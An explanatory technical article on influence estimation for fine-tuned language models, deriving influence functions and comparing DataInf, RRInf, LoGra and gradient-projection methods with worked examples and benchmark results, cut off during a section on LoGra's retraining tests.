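# Influence estimation for fine-tuned language models: DataInf, LoGra and gradient projection

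## What does an influence score measure, and why is it hard to compute for a language model?

Influence estimation methods trace a machine-learning model's outputs back to its training examples. Each method gives every training example an influence score, which estimates how far that example pushed the model towards or away from a given output. The idea comes from the robust statistics of the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning.

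For language models, a typical case begins with fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. A developer might fine-tune a chat model on ten thousand conversations and find that the new model answers dangerous requests that the old one refused. Very few of the conversations may be responsible. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on 20 harmful examples mixed with about 230 harmless ones raised its attack success rate (the share of harmful requests it complies with) from 0.24% to about 90%. The *DATE-LM* benchmark for finding such examples (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) hides fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. The developer wants a list of the training examples ranked by their responsibility for the bad output, as *Where Did It Go Wrong?*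 (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) formulates the problem.

The direct way to get that list is to delete one example, fine-tune again, compare the two models, and repeat this for each of the ten thousand examples. An influence function estimates the result of each run without retraining the model.

### From an example to a score

A language model's loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the example's text, so likely text has a low loss. The gradient of the loss is a list of numbers, one per trainable weight. It gives the direction of weight change in which the loss rises fastest and how fast it rises, and a training step moves the weights the other way.

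The length of that list depends on the kind of fine-tuning. Most of the work on fine-tuned models uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA). *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced this method, which freezes the original weights and trains only small low-rank matrices added to them. A frozen matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has nearly 17 million weights, while the two thin matrices in its rank-4 LoRA adapter have 32,768 in total. On GPT-3, LoRA cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000.

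The derivation of the influence function takes three steps. Start from weights $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ training examples, and give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ in that average:

$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i,\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(z,\theta)$$

Next, find how the optimal weights move. At a minimum the gradient of the whole expression is zero, and it must stay zero as $\varepsilon$ grows. Differentiating that condition at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives

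$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1} g_z$$

where $g_z$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$ and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The Hessian records how steeply the training loss curves in each direction. Koh and Liang describe its inverse as a measure of the other examples' "resistance": the weights move easily where the rest of the data hardly cares, and barely at all where a move would spoil the fit.

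The last step asks what this shift does to the loss on a reference example $r$, the output under investigation. By the chain rule, that loss changes at the rate $g_r^\top \, d\theta/d\varepsilon$, which is $-g_r^\top H^{-1} g_z$. Dropping the minus sign turns a fall in loss into a positive score:

$$\text{influence}(z, r) = g_r^\top H^{-1} g_z$$

The score is the reference gradient times the inverse curvature matrix times the training gradient. Deleting $z$ amounts to setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted rise in the reference loss is the score divided by $n$.

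A model with two weights shows how the middle term affects the score. Suppose the curvature is 4 along the first weight and 0.5 along the second, and the reference gradient is (1, 1). A training example with gradient (2, 0) scores 2/4 = 0.5, while one with gradient (0, 1) scores 1/0.5 = 2. The second example scores higher despite its shorter gradient because the training loss rises more slowly as the second weight moves away from its trained value.

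From here on, a positive score means that training on the example makes the reference output more likely. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) uses this convention for language models, as does *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024), which introduced LoGra. Koh and Liang keep the minus sign, as does *DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023), where a large positive value marks an example that raises the validation loss. Anyone who moves between the DataInf and LoGra papers without flipping the sign will read the ranking in reverse.

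### Clean and harmful reference sets

The reference is usually a set of examples. Averaging their gradients before applying the formula gives the same result as averaging the scores computed for each example separately. Which end of the ranking to inspect depends on the set chosen.

If the reference set is clean, such as validation data with trusted labels, mislabeled training examples should have the most negative scores. Suppose someone has labeled an enthusiastic film review "negative". Training on it makes the model less likely to label similar reviews correctly, which raises the loss on the clean set and gives the example a negative score.

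When the reference set is harmful, the suspect training examples rank at the top, because those that made harmful responses more likely have the most positive scores. The reference examples can be harmful responses that the misbehaving model produced or, as in the benchmark of Jiao and colleagues, unsafe prompts and responses held out from the same sources as the unsafe examples hidden in the training data.

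Koh and Liang also scored each example against itself, for cases where no trusted data exist. An example's self-influence estimates how much worse the model would do on that example if it were removed from the training set. It is high for examples that the rest of the data does not support. They flipped 10% of the labels in a training set of 4,147 emails labeled spam or non-spam, then simulated a person checking the emails in order of self-influence. This found the flipped labels faster than checking the emails with the highest loss first.

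### Making the curvature matrix manageable

The formula is hard to compute because its middle term involves a curvature matrix, which has one row and one column for every trainable weight. The memory needed to store the matrix grows with the square of the number of weights, and the time needed to invert it grows with the cube. For a LoRA adapter with a million weights, the matrix has a trillion entries and takes up four terabytes at 32-bit precision. For all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, it would have 64 billion billion entries.

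Second derivatives are also costly in themselves, and away from a minimum they can describe a surface that curves downwards, for which the derivation makes no sense. Researchers therefore replace the Hessian with an average outer product of gradients:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\, g_i^\top$$

Each term is a square matrix containing the product of every pair of entries in one example's gradient. Kwon and colleagues justify the swap with an identity from statistics, under which the Hessian and the outer product have the same expected value when the loss is a negative log-probability. But that expectation is taken over outputs sampled from the model, whereas Kwon and colleagues use the labels in the training data. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) scored pretraining text for models of up to 52 billion parameters.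 They warn that training labels give a matrix with less favourable properties, and instead sample the outputs from the model. For language models, this yields the Gauss–Newton matrix, a version of the Hessian that treats the network as linear around its current weights and so never has negative curvature. It remains the usual choice in recent work such as *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026). The Gauss–Newton matrix omits the curvature of the network itself. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) point out that this curvature may matter for attribution even though optimisation researchers judged it dispensable for training networks.

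An average of $n$ outer products has a rank of at most $n$. With ten thousand examples and a million weights, the matrix therefore has at least 990,000 directions with no curvature, and even one such direction means it has no inverse. Damping fixes this by adding a small positive number $\lambda$ to every diagonal entry, which gives every direction some curvature. Kwon and colleagues set $\lambda$ separately for each layer, to a tenth of the average squared gradient entry.

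Damping changes the scores as well as making them computable. Choe and colleagues show that it multiplies the contribution of a direction with curvature $c$ by $c/(c+\lambda)$, which barely changes the contribution of high-curvature directions and shrinks that of low-curvature ones toward zero. In the two-weight example, a heavy damping of 10 brings the scores to 2/14 = 0.14 and 1/10.5 = 0.10, which reverses the ranking because the curvature now has little effect. Li and colleagues argued in 2024 that curvature has little effect in LoRA-tuned models generally, since a low-rank curvature matrix plus damping is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. Low rank alone is not enough to support this conclusion. If the matrix is built from the training gradients, every training gradient lies within the directions that have curvature, so the effect of damping depends on how large $\lambda$ is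 compared with the curvature in those directions.

A third economy is to keep one block of the matrix per layer and set everything between layers to zero. The inverse of such a matrix consists of the inverses of its blocks, and the score becomes a sum of one term per layer. If the million LoRA weights are spread evenly over 32 layers, the four terabytes shrink to 32 blocks of about four gigabytes, which a computer can invert one at a time. The loss is any interaction between layers. The target that most methods now aim at is this damped, layer-by-layer version:

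$$\text{influence}(z, r) = \sum_{l} g_{r,l}^\top \left(G_l + \lambda_l I\right)^{-1} g_{z,l}$$

For many models, even these blocks are too large to invert, and two older methods avoid inverting them directly. One of them, LiSSA, starts from the reference gradient and repeatedly refines an estimate of that gradient's product with the inverse matrix. Each step multiplies the current estimate by a curvature matrix computed from a small batch of data. LiSSA doesn't store a matrix, but it may take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much compute as a gradient, and it can fail to converge.

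EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates each layer's block using two much smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. It uses their eigenvectors to define a set of directions and measures the curvature along each one. Inverting the block then only requires dividing by these curvatures plus $\lambda$.

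Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as accurate as LiSSA and much faster. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) puts EK-FAC's error well below LiSSA's for large models, but this argument relies on the assumption that EK-FAC has the right directions and errs only in the curvature along them. Hong and colleagues note that the directions can be wrong too. In their experiments, which used small networks trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, better curvature matrices consistently gave better scores, and the eigenvalue correction fixed the largest single source of error. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, saw no clear benefit from the same correction on GPT-2-type language models and left it out.

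Influence estimation still requires a gradient from every training example. Computing these gradients takes about as much compute as one training pass over the data, which Choe and colleagues estimate often costs more than a million dollars for pretraining. Processing a fine-tuning set of ten thousand examples once takes far less compute. Storage is the harder problem because a single full gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model fills 32 gigabytes, and without stored gradients, each new investigation must compute them all again. DataInf replaces the matrix inversion with a closed formula, while LoGra compresses the gradients as it computes them so that they fit on disk.

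### What the derivation assumes

The three steps hold when the loss is strictly convex in the weights, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and training has reached that point. A fine-tuned network meets neither condition. Li and colleagues write that the cross-entropy loss of language models is strongly convex, but this can be true only of the loss as a function of the model's outputs, not of its weights. With LoRA, the best weights are never unique, because doubling one of the two thin matrices and halving the other leaves the model unchanged. Developers also stop training early to save money or avoid overfitting.

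The accuracy of an influence score depends on what it is expected to predict. Koh and Liang tested a small image network that had not converged. They deleted an example and continued training from the existing weights, and their predictions correlated at 0.86 with the measured changes in loss. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared the scores with retraining from scratch, on tasks that included language modelling, and found a poor match. They split the gap into five parts. Most of it came from the different starting point, the pull that damping exerts towards the existing weights, and the unfinished training. Errors in solving the equations were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

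Influence scores do closely track a quantity that Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. This is the change in the model when one adjusts the weight of a single training example while keeping the model's parameters and other predictions close to their current values. An influence score thus describes a small local change to the finished model. It is a poor guide to the result of a new training run, which also varies by chance between runs on identical data. The local estimate may well be enough for finding suspicious examples, but the derivation does not show whether it is.

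### Simpler scores and how to compare them

Since there is no theoretical guarantee, the elaborate scores are worth their extra computation only if they outperform simpler ones. The gradient dot product, called Hessian-free or Grad-Dot in the papers, leaves out the curvature matrix and computes $g_r^\top g_z$. It favours examples with long gradients, whatever their content, and these are often examples the model fits badly. Gradient cosine similarity (Grad-Sim or Grad-Cos) prevents this by first scaling both gradients to length one. Sindlinger and colleagues apply the same scaling to their curvature-based scores, to keep a few outliers from dominating the ranking.

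Representation similarity (RepSim) uses no gradients. It compares the model's internal activations on the training example with those on the reference example. This measures how similarly the model represents the two, but does not estimate how training on one affected the model's behavior on the other. Jiao and colleagues class it as a baseline, not an attribution method.

To compare influence scores, researchers plant known bad examples in a training set and check where each method ranks them. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad example ranks above a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. When bad examples are rare, AUC can make a method look better than it is. Suppose 100 of 10,000 examples are bad, and a method ranks 500 good examples first, then all the bad ones, then the rest. Its AUC is about 0.95, but a reviewer working down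 the list would read 500 good examples before reaching a bad one.

The problem is visible in the AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. To calculate it, we find the share of bad examples among everything ranked at least as high as each bad example, then average those shares. A random ranking scores roughly the proportion of bad examples in the data, here 0.01, while the ranking just described scores about 0.09.

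## How does DataInf work, and does it find mislabeled examples?

DataInf estimates the damped, layer-by-layer influence score without building a curvature matrix for any layer. It uses an algebraic approximation to replace a computationally demanding matrix inversion with a sum of dot products. Kwon and colleagues released it in 2023 and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2024.

### Swapping the inverse and the average

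Within a layer, the exact calculation averages the outer products of all training gradients, adds the damping and inverts the result. DataInf inverts first and averages afterwards:

$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\right)\right)^{-1} \approx \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\right)^{-1}$$

The two sides differ even for ordinary numbers. The average of 2 and 4 is 3, whose inverse is about 0.33, while the average of their inverses, 1/2 and 1/4, is 0.375.

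The gain is that each matrix on the right is easy to invert. It is a multiple of the identity plus a single outer product, and the Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard identity for such matrices, gives its inverse directly:

$$\left(g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\right)^{-1} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(I - \frac{g_i g_i^\top}{\lambda + \lVert g_i\rVert^2}\right)$$

Averaging these inverses and multiplying by the reference gradient on one side and the gradient of example $z$ on the other yields the DataInf score for one layer:

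$$\text{DataInf}(z, r) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(g_r^\top g_z - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(g_r^\top g_i)(g_i^\top g_z)}{\lambda + \lVert g_i\rVert^2}\right)$$

Everything in the brackets except the damping is a dot product between gradients. The leading term is the plain gradient dot product for $r$ and $z$. The sum subtracts the part of that product that lies along directions many training gradients share. The full score adds the results from all layers.

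### Order of computation and cost

Computed directly, the formula needs the dot product of every pair of training gradients, about 20 million for 4,500 examples. The algorithm of Kwon and colleagues avoids this. It first computes the gradient of every training example and the average gradient of the reference set. For each layer, it then sets the damping and goes through the training examples once, subtracting a multiple of each training gradient from the reference gradient. This leaves one corrected reference vector per layer. A training example's score is the dot product of its gradient with that vector, summed over layers. A new reference example requires new corrected vectors, but the training gradients stay the same.

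For $n$ training examples and $L$ layers of $D$ weights each, the costs grow as follows:

| Method | Time | Memory for the inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inversion | $nD^2L + D^3L$ | $D^2$ |
| LiSSA, basic version | $nD^2L$ | $D^2$ |
| LiSSA, accelerated version | $nDL$ | $D$ |
| DataInf | $nDL$ | $D$ |

Kwon and colleagues ran the accelerated version of LiSSA, which they describe in a footnote, so DataInf's advantage in their experiments is a constant factor that comes from making one pass instead of ten iterations. The memory column also leaves out the training gradients, which require storing $nDL$ numbers unless the program recomputes them.

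### How much of the curvature correction remains

For example, a layer might have two weights, damping of 1, training gradients (1, 0) and (0, 2), and reference gradient (1, 1). The average outer product of the training gradients has 0.5 and 2 on its diagonal. Damping raises these to 1.5 and 3, so the exact inverse has 0.67 and 0.33. DataInf instead inverts one damped matrix per example, with diagonals (2, 1) and (1, 5), and averages the inverses to get 0.75 and 0.6.

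| Score | Gradient (1, 0) | Gradient (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| DataInf | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| Gradient dot product | 1 | 2 |

The exact score rates the two examples equally. The dot product favours the longer gradient two to one, and DataInf lands in between.

A short derivation, which is not in the DataInf paper, shows why DataInf corrects too little. The exact inverse and DataInf's approximation both have the form $\frac{1}{\lambda}(I - C)$, where the correction matrix $C$ determines how much each direction shrinks relative to the plain dot product. DataInf's $C$ is the average of $g_i g_i^\top / (\lambda + \lVert g_i\rVert^2)$. Its trace, the total shrinkage over all perpendicular directions, is the average of $\lVert g_i\rVert^2 / (\lambda + \lVert g_i\rVert^2)$, which is always below 1. The exact $C$ shrinks a direction with curvature $c$ by $c/(c+\lambda)$. Each of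 these fractions is also below 1, but their sum can approach the number of directions that the training gradients span. In the two-weight example, the total shrinkage is 0.65 for DataInf and 1 for the exact score.

The gap is much larger at realistic sizes. Suppose a layer has 10,000 weights, its training gradients are equally long and spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, and the damping is a tenth of the average squared gradient entry, as Kwon and colleagues set it. The exact score shrinks a gradient's component along each of these directions by 99.9%, while DataInf shrinks it by 1%. But if nearly all training gradients point the same way, DataInf can remove almost all of the component along that direction. It behaves like a dot product that discounts what most of the training set has in common.

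The undercorrection is systematic because the average of the inverses is never smaller than the inverse of the average. An example's self-influence under DataInf always lies between the exact value and the dot product divided by $\lambda$, but the score for two different gradients can fall outside that range.

### The error bound

Kwon and colleagues prove that the swap's error, measured by how much it can stretch a vector, grows at most with the square of the number of weights in a layer. The proof assumes bounded gradient entries, and the damping $\lambda$ must also stay away from zero because the bound's constant contains $1/\lambda^3$. They conclude that DataInf suits LoRA, which trains few weights per layer. In RoBERTa-large, one attention matrix they adapted has about a million weights, while its rank-4 adapter has 8,192, which makes the bound about 16,000 times smaller.

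They add that the bound may be pessimistic. It is, because both inverses have eigenvalues between 0 and $1/\lambda$, so their difference can never exceed $1/\lambda$, however large the layer. This simpler limit doesn't show that the approximation is accurate, since $1/\lambda$ is also the size of the inverse with no curvature correction. But it does mean that the quadratic growth comes from the proof and is not an observed rate. Zhang and Amiri (2025), in *Toward Efficient Influence Function*, treat it as a rate when they write that DataInf's errors scale quadratically with model size.

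Zhou, Fan and Jaggi (2024), in *HyperINF*, measured DataInf's error using up to 12,800 random vectors, each with up to 4,096 entries, in place of gradients. The error grew with the number of entries per vector. Random vectors are a hard case for DataInf because they spread over all directions. Zhou and colleagues also used a tenth of the damping that Kwon and colleagues' rule would give.

The size of such an error also poorly predicts how accurate the rankings are. With 12,800 random vectors of 512 entries, the true inverse is roughly the identity matrix, while DataInf's approximation is about 100 times the identity. DataInf's scores would be about 100 times too large but in nearly the right order. The wrong scale distorts the total when it differs between layers, because some layers then count for too much.

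### Finding flipped labels

In their main tests, in 2023–24, Kwon and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, as a text classifier. They used data from four yes-or-no tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of English language tests. They flipped 20% of the training labels at random and scored every training example against a validation set.

The DataInf paper compared each method with the exact damped score. On MRPC, where the task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, DataInf's scores at LoRA rank 1 had a correlation of 0.64 with the exact ones, compared with 0.50 for the dot product and 0.45 for LiSSA. DataInf stayed ahead at ranks 2 and 4, though its correlation generally fell as the rank rose. Even 0.64 is loose agreement, since it leaves nearly 60% of the variance in the exact scores unexplained.

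DataInf had a higher AUC for finding the flipped labels than the dot product and LiSSA on all four tasks, and about the same AUC as the exact score. Scoring 4,500 examples from QQP, a set of question pairs from the website Quora, took 13 seconds with DataInf, 70 with LiSSA and 11,279 with exact inversion. Kwon and colleagues then trained a new model from scratch on the 70% of examples that DataInf rated most helpful. On every task except MRPC, the new model was more accurate than one trained on the full, partly mislabeled set.

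On some tasks, DataInf found flipped labels better than the exact influence score it approximates. This is possible because influence and mislabeling are different properties, and Kwon and colleagues point out that a correctly labeled but ambiguous example, close to the boundary between two classes, can also have a large influence. They also suspect that damping hurts the exact score.

Gradient length may be part of the explanation. Wrong labels tend to produce long gradients, and a full curvature correction can cancel that signal, as it did in the two-weight example. But length can't be the whole explanation, because then the uncorrected dot product would have done best.

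### Exact scores as a ridge regression

Tu, Chen and Du (2025), in *RRInf*, do without DataInf's swap. They prove that the exact damped scores are the solution of a ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on large coefficients. The fit tries to rebuild the reference gradient, multiplied by $n$, as a weighted sum of training gradients, and the weights it finds are the influence scores. In matrix form, the list of scores $s$ satisfies

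$$(K + n\lambda I)\, s = n\, k_r$$

where $K$ contains the dot products between all pairs of training gradients, and $k_r$ those between each training gradient and the reference gradient. In the two-weight example, $K$ has 1 and 4 on its diagonal, $k_r$ is (1, 2) and $n\lambda$ is 2. Both scores come out at 0.67, as they should.

This system has one row per training example instead of one per weight. For 4,500 examples, $K$ takes up 81 megabytes, which an ordinary solver can handle. Computing exact scores for a small fine-tuning set therefore need not take as long as the 11,279 seconds on QQP. But with a million examples, $K$ would take up four terabytes.

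RRInf approaches the solution in small steps, each using the gradient entries of one randomly chosen weight across all training examples. For stability, Tu and colleagues divide each step by the sum of the squares of those entries. This changes the regression, because weights with small gradients now count as much as those with large ones. The proof of exactness therefore covers the original regression but not the algorithm they ran.

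Tu and colleagues and Zhang and Amiri repeated the flipped-label test on RoBERTa. Zhang and Amiri also tried compressing each gradient to 16 numbers and inverting the resulting small curvature matrix. The table gives AUC on the four tasks shared by the two papers. Zhang and Amiri's figures are for LoRA rank 2. In QNLI, the model judges whether a passage answers a question, and in SST-2, whether a film review is positive.

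| Test and method | MRPC | QNLI | QQP | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Amiri: exact | 0.832 | 0.794 | 0.807 | 0.802 |
| Zhang and Amiri: compressed (principal components) | 0.833 | 0.792 | 0.803 | 0.932 |
| Zhang and Amiri: DataInf | 0.789 | 0.753 | 0.723 | 0.934 |
| Zhang and Amiri: dot product | 0.687 | 0.639 | 0.666 | 0.814 |
| Tu and colleagues: RRInf | 0.757 | 0.584 | 0.734 | 0.885 |
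| Tu and colleagues: DataInf | 0.700 | 0.536 | 0.704 | 0.836 |
| Tu and colleagues: dot product | 0.676 | 0.501 | 0.639 | 0.456 |

DataInf beats the dot product throughout, which supports the original finding, but it beats the exact score only on SST-2. Inverting a small matrix exactly does at least about as well as DataInf on every task. It was also faster, taking 4.8 seconds on QNLI at rank 8 compared with 13.4 for DataInf.

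RRInf leads DataInf by three to six points here and takes about the same time. On RTE, a fifth task, which is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, DataInf scored 0.497 and RRInf 0.520, so neither was useful. Tu and colleagues did not run the exact score, so it is unclear whether RRInf does better because it approximates that score more closely or because of its reweighting.

The absolute AUC values vary widely between papers and between runs. DataInf's AUC on QNLI is 0.753 in one paper and 0.536 in the other, and Zhang and Amiri report a standard deviation of 0.144 over five runs.

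Zhou and colleagues found that DataInf had a smaller advantage over the dot product at rank 16. They simulated a reviewer who checks the 20% of the data that each method ranked most suspicious. Checking 20% at random would find 20% of the flipped labels. Averaged over six GLUE tasks, the reviewer found 51.7% with DataInf, 49.5% with the dot product, and 57.7% with Zhou and colleagues' own method, which repeatedly refines the inverse of a smaller curvature matrix.

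### Matching classes in Llama-2

No one has a list of the truly influential training examples for a model that generates text, so for Llama-2-13B-chat, Kwon and colleagues checked whether training examples of the same class as a test example scored highest. They built three datasets, each with ten classes, and 90 training and 10 test examples per class. They computed the AUC with same-class examples in place of mislabeled ones, and recall as the share of same-class examples among the 90 highest-scoring training examples.

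| Dataset | Dot product: AUC | Dot product: recall | DataInf: AUC | DataInf: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence transformations | 0.999 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Math problems without reasoning | 0.770 | 0.258 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Math problems with reasoning | 0.772 | 0.258 | 1.000 | 0.996 |

LiSSA is missing because it often failed to converge. The gap on the math problems may be large because all the math gradients share a large component, which DataInf can remove, leaving the differences between classes. Kwon and colleagues did not test this explanation.

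These nearly perfect results are weaker evidence than they look. Each math class is a single template with different numbers filled in, so examples of the same class share almost all their words. *Outlier Gradient Analysis* (2024) describes the task as essentially a measurement of similarity.

A training example can be similar to a test example but have little influence on it, or influence it despite being different. Removing one of 90 nearly identical examples might change nothing. Three of the templates, about hours of reading, the area of a garden and weekly savings, all require multiplying two numbers, so practice on one could well help with another, but the metric would count a high score between them as an error. Kwon and colleagues call the test a proxy.

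Tu and colleagues used a harder version, with school math problems from the SVAMP dataset grouped by arithmetic operation. On the same Llama model, DataInf's AUC was 0.657 and its recall was 39%, where guessing would give 25%. RRInf was only slightly better, at 0.675 and 42%, but it took 141 seconds compared with DataInf's 1,124 because it scores all test examples together.

### Comparisons with retraining

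A stricter test first confirms that the training data in question affect the model's answers. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a second model without any of the sentences that contained a given grammatical construction or fact, and kept the test cases that only the full model got right. They then checked whether influence scores recovered the removed sentences. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the construction or fact. They did not test DataInf.

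Zhang and Amiri tested DataInf by fine-tuning all the weights of GPT-2 on 1,000 news texts, then training again on only the most influential ones. With the top 20%, DataInf's selection gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 16.87, against 16.90 for the dot product and 17.05 for a random choice. With the top 5%, DataInf did worse than random, at 18.04 against 17.43. Kwon and colleagues don't recommend DataInf for full fine-tuning, but the result suggests that a method that finds flipped labels well doesn't necessarily select good training texts.

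Whether a more faithful curvature matrix would help depends on what the scores are compared with. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) compared scores with the effect of training the finished model further. Scores without curvature sometimes matched that effect well, but the match got worse as the extra training went on. Influence functions were steadier but surprisingly less accurate.

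Hong and colleagues did find that better curvature approximations gave more accurate scores on small networks. They instead judged the scores by retraining about 5,000 times per setting on random halves of the data. The size of the matrix error was again a poor guide to the loss in accuracy. Early in training, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix caused under 4% of the total matrix error but about 72% of the lost accuracy. They did not test DataInf either, so their results give a reason to expect that its undercorrection reduces accuracy, but no estimate of how much.

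## How do LoGra and other projection methods make gradients small enough to store?

DataInf makes the curvature correction cheap, but it leaves every training gradient at full length. Projection methods shorten the gradients themselves. They multiply each one by a fixed projection matrix $P$, which turns millions of numbers into a few thousand, and save the result. To answer a later query, a program compresses the reference gradient in the same way and compares it with the saved vectors:

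$$\text{influence}(z, r) \approx (P g_r)^\top \left(P G P^\top + \lambda I\right)^{-1} (P g_z)$$

The matrix in the middle is small as well, because $PGP^\top$ is simply the average outer product of the compressed gradients.

TRAK (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) fills $P$ with random +1s and −1s, and its published version keeps 4,000 numbers per example. Each number is a sum of all the gradient's entries with random signs, and over thousands of these sums the errors in a dot product largely cancel. TRAK also takes the gradient of the log-odds of the correct output, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, instead of the loss.

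LESS (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to fine-tuning, where it selects training examples that resemble a small target set. It computes gradients only for the weights of a LoRA adapter, which leaves less to compress. Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales each weight's update using a running record of past gradients, so LESS replaces the raw training gradient with the step Adam would take. It then compares examples by cosine similarity.

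For large models, the compression itself becomes the bottleneck. Choe and colleagues calculate that a plain projection matrix that reduces each gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model to about 4,000 numbers would take up 128 terabytes. Multiplying a gradient by this matrix usually takes more compute than producing the gradient. TRAK's specialised GPU code reduces the memory needed for the matrix, but TRAK still has to compute each full gradient before compressing it, while LoGra needs neither the large matrix nor the full gradient.

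### Projecting before multiplying

LoGra relies on the way a linear layer's gradient arises. For each token $t$, the layer receives a list of input activations $x_t$. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients from the model's output backwards, then supplies $d_t$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient for the layer's weights is the sum of the outer products $d_t x_t^\top$ over all tokens. LoGra uses one small matrix $P_i$ to shorten the activations and another, $P_o$, to shorten the output gradients, and only then multiplies them:

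$$P_o \left(\sum_t d_t\, x_t^\top\right) P_i^\top = \sum_t (P_o d_t)(P_i x_t)^\top$$

LoGra gets the same result as applying the same two projections to the full gradient, but it never forms that gradient. For example, a token might have activations (1, 2) and output gradient (3, −1), with projections (1, 1) for the activations and (1, 0) for the output gradient. The full gradient then has rows (3, 6) and (−1, −2). The output gradient's projection keeps the first row, and the activations' projection adds up its entries to give 9. LoGra instead reduces the activations to 1 + 2 = 3 and the output gradient to 3, then multiplies them to get 9.

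In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the gradient has 16.8 million entries. A plain projection matrix that compresses it to 4,096 numbers has about 69 billion entries and takes up 275 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. LoGra uses two smaller matrices to project the layer's input vector and the gradient with respect to its output from 4,096 entries to 64 each. The outer product of the two projected vectors has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries. The two matrices have about 524,000 entries in total and take up two megabytes at the same precision.

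Choe and colleagues implement this by adding three matrices, applied in sequence, beside each linear layer. These are $P_i$, a small square matrix of zeros, and the transpose of $P_o$. Because the middle matrix is zero, the add-on doesn't change the model's output. But the gradient of that matrix is exactly the layer's compressed gradient, and standard automatic differentiation computes it. The add-on is like a LoRA adapter with an extra matrix in the middle, but it is never trained. Their software package, LogIX, records these gradients through hooks, which are functions that run whenever a layer does, so a developer can add it to an existing training script in a few lines.

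### Which directions to keep

Compression discards information, but Choe and colleagues argue that influence scores don't need all of it. Damping already reduces the weight of low-curvature directions, and a projection can remove them entirely. This argument led them to a version based on principal component analysis (PCA), which fills the projection matrices with the directions along which a layer's activations and output gradients are largest on average, instead of with random numbers.

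The argument supports only the PCA version, since a random projection mixes strong and weak directions. In the LoGra paper's tests, PCA beat random projection on two image tasks but did relatively poorly on GPT-2. The paper suggests that its method of finding the strongest directions, which suits simple networks, may fail on transformers. It used random projections for all the larger models, so LoGra needs a different justification at that scale.

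The usual one is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. It guarantees that a random projection roughly preserves the distances among $n$ vectors if the compressed length grows with the logarithm of $n$. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, point out that this is not enough, because projection also changes the matrix that the formula inverts. Without damping, they prove, projection preserves the scores only if it keeps all the directions spanned by the training gradients distinct. That typically takes at least one number per training example. With damping, the required length grows instead with the effective dimension:

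$$d_\lambda = \sum_j \frac{c_j}{c_j + \lambda}$$

Here $c_j$ is the curvature along direction $j$. The same sum gave the total shrinkage of the exact score in the comparison with DataInf. Suppose the training gradients span 10,000 directions, 100 with a curvature of 1 and the rest with a curvature of 0.0001. With damping of 0.01, the effective dimension is about 197.

The theorem gives the rate at which the required projection length grows, but not a specific length to use. Its error margin is also relative to the undamped self-influence of the two examples, which can be far larger than the damped score. Heavy damping therefore makes the guarantee easier to meet but less informative. For two-sided projections like LoGra's, each side must be long enough for its own effective dimension. The proof for this case assumes that the curvature matrix splits into an input factor and an output factor,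 as it does in K-FAC (EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction). Choe and colleagues compute their curvature matrix directly from the compressed gradients, without this assumption.

Projection also introduces error through the reference gradient, part of which usually lies outside the span of the training gradients. That part doesn't affect the score in the exact formula, but some of it does after projection. Hu and colleagues show that their bound on this error is inversely proportional to the square root of the compressed length, so halving the bound requires a compressed vector four times as long.

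### Retraining tests and the Llama run

Choe and colleagues tested LoGra's accuracy on two image classifiers and GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia text, all small enough to retrain up to 1,800 times. In one test, they removed the examples that a method ranked highest, retrained the model several times from different random seeds, and measured how much its output changed.

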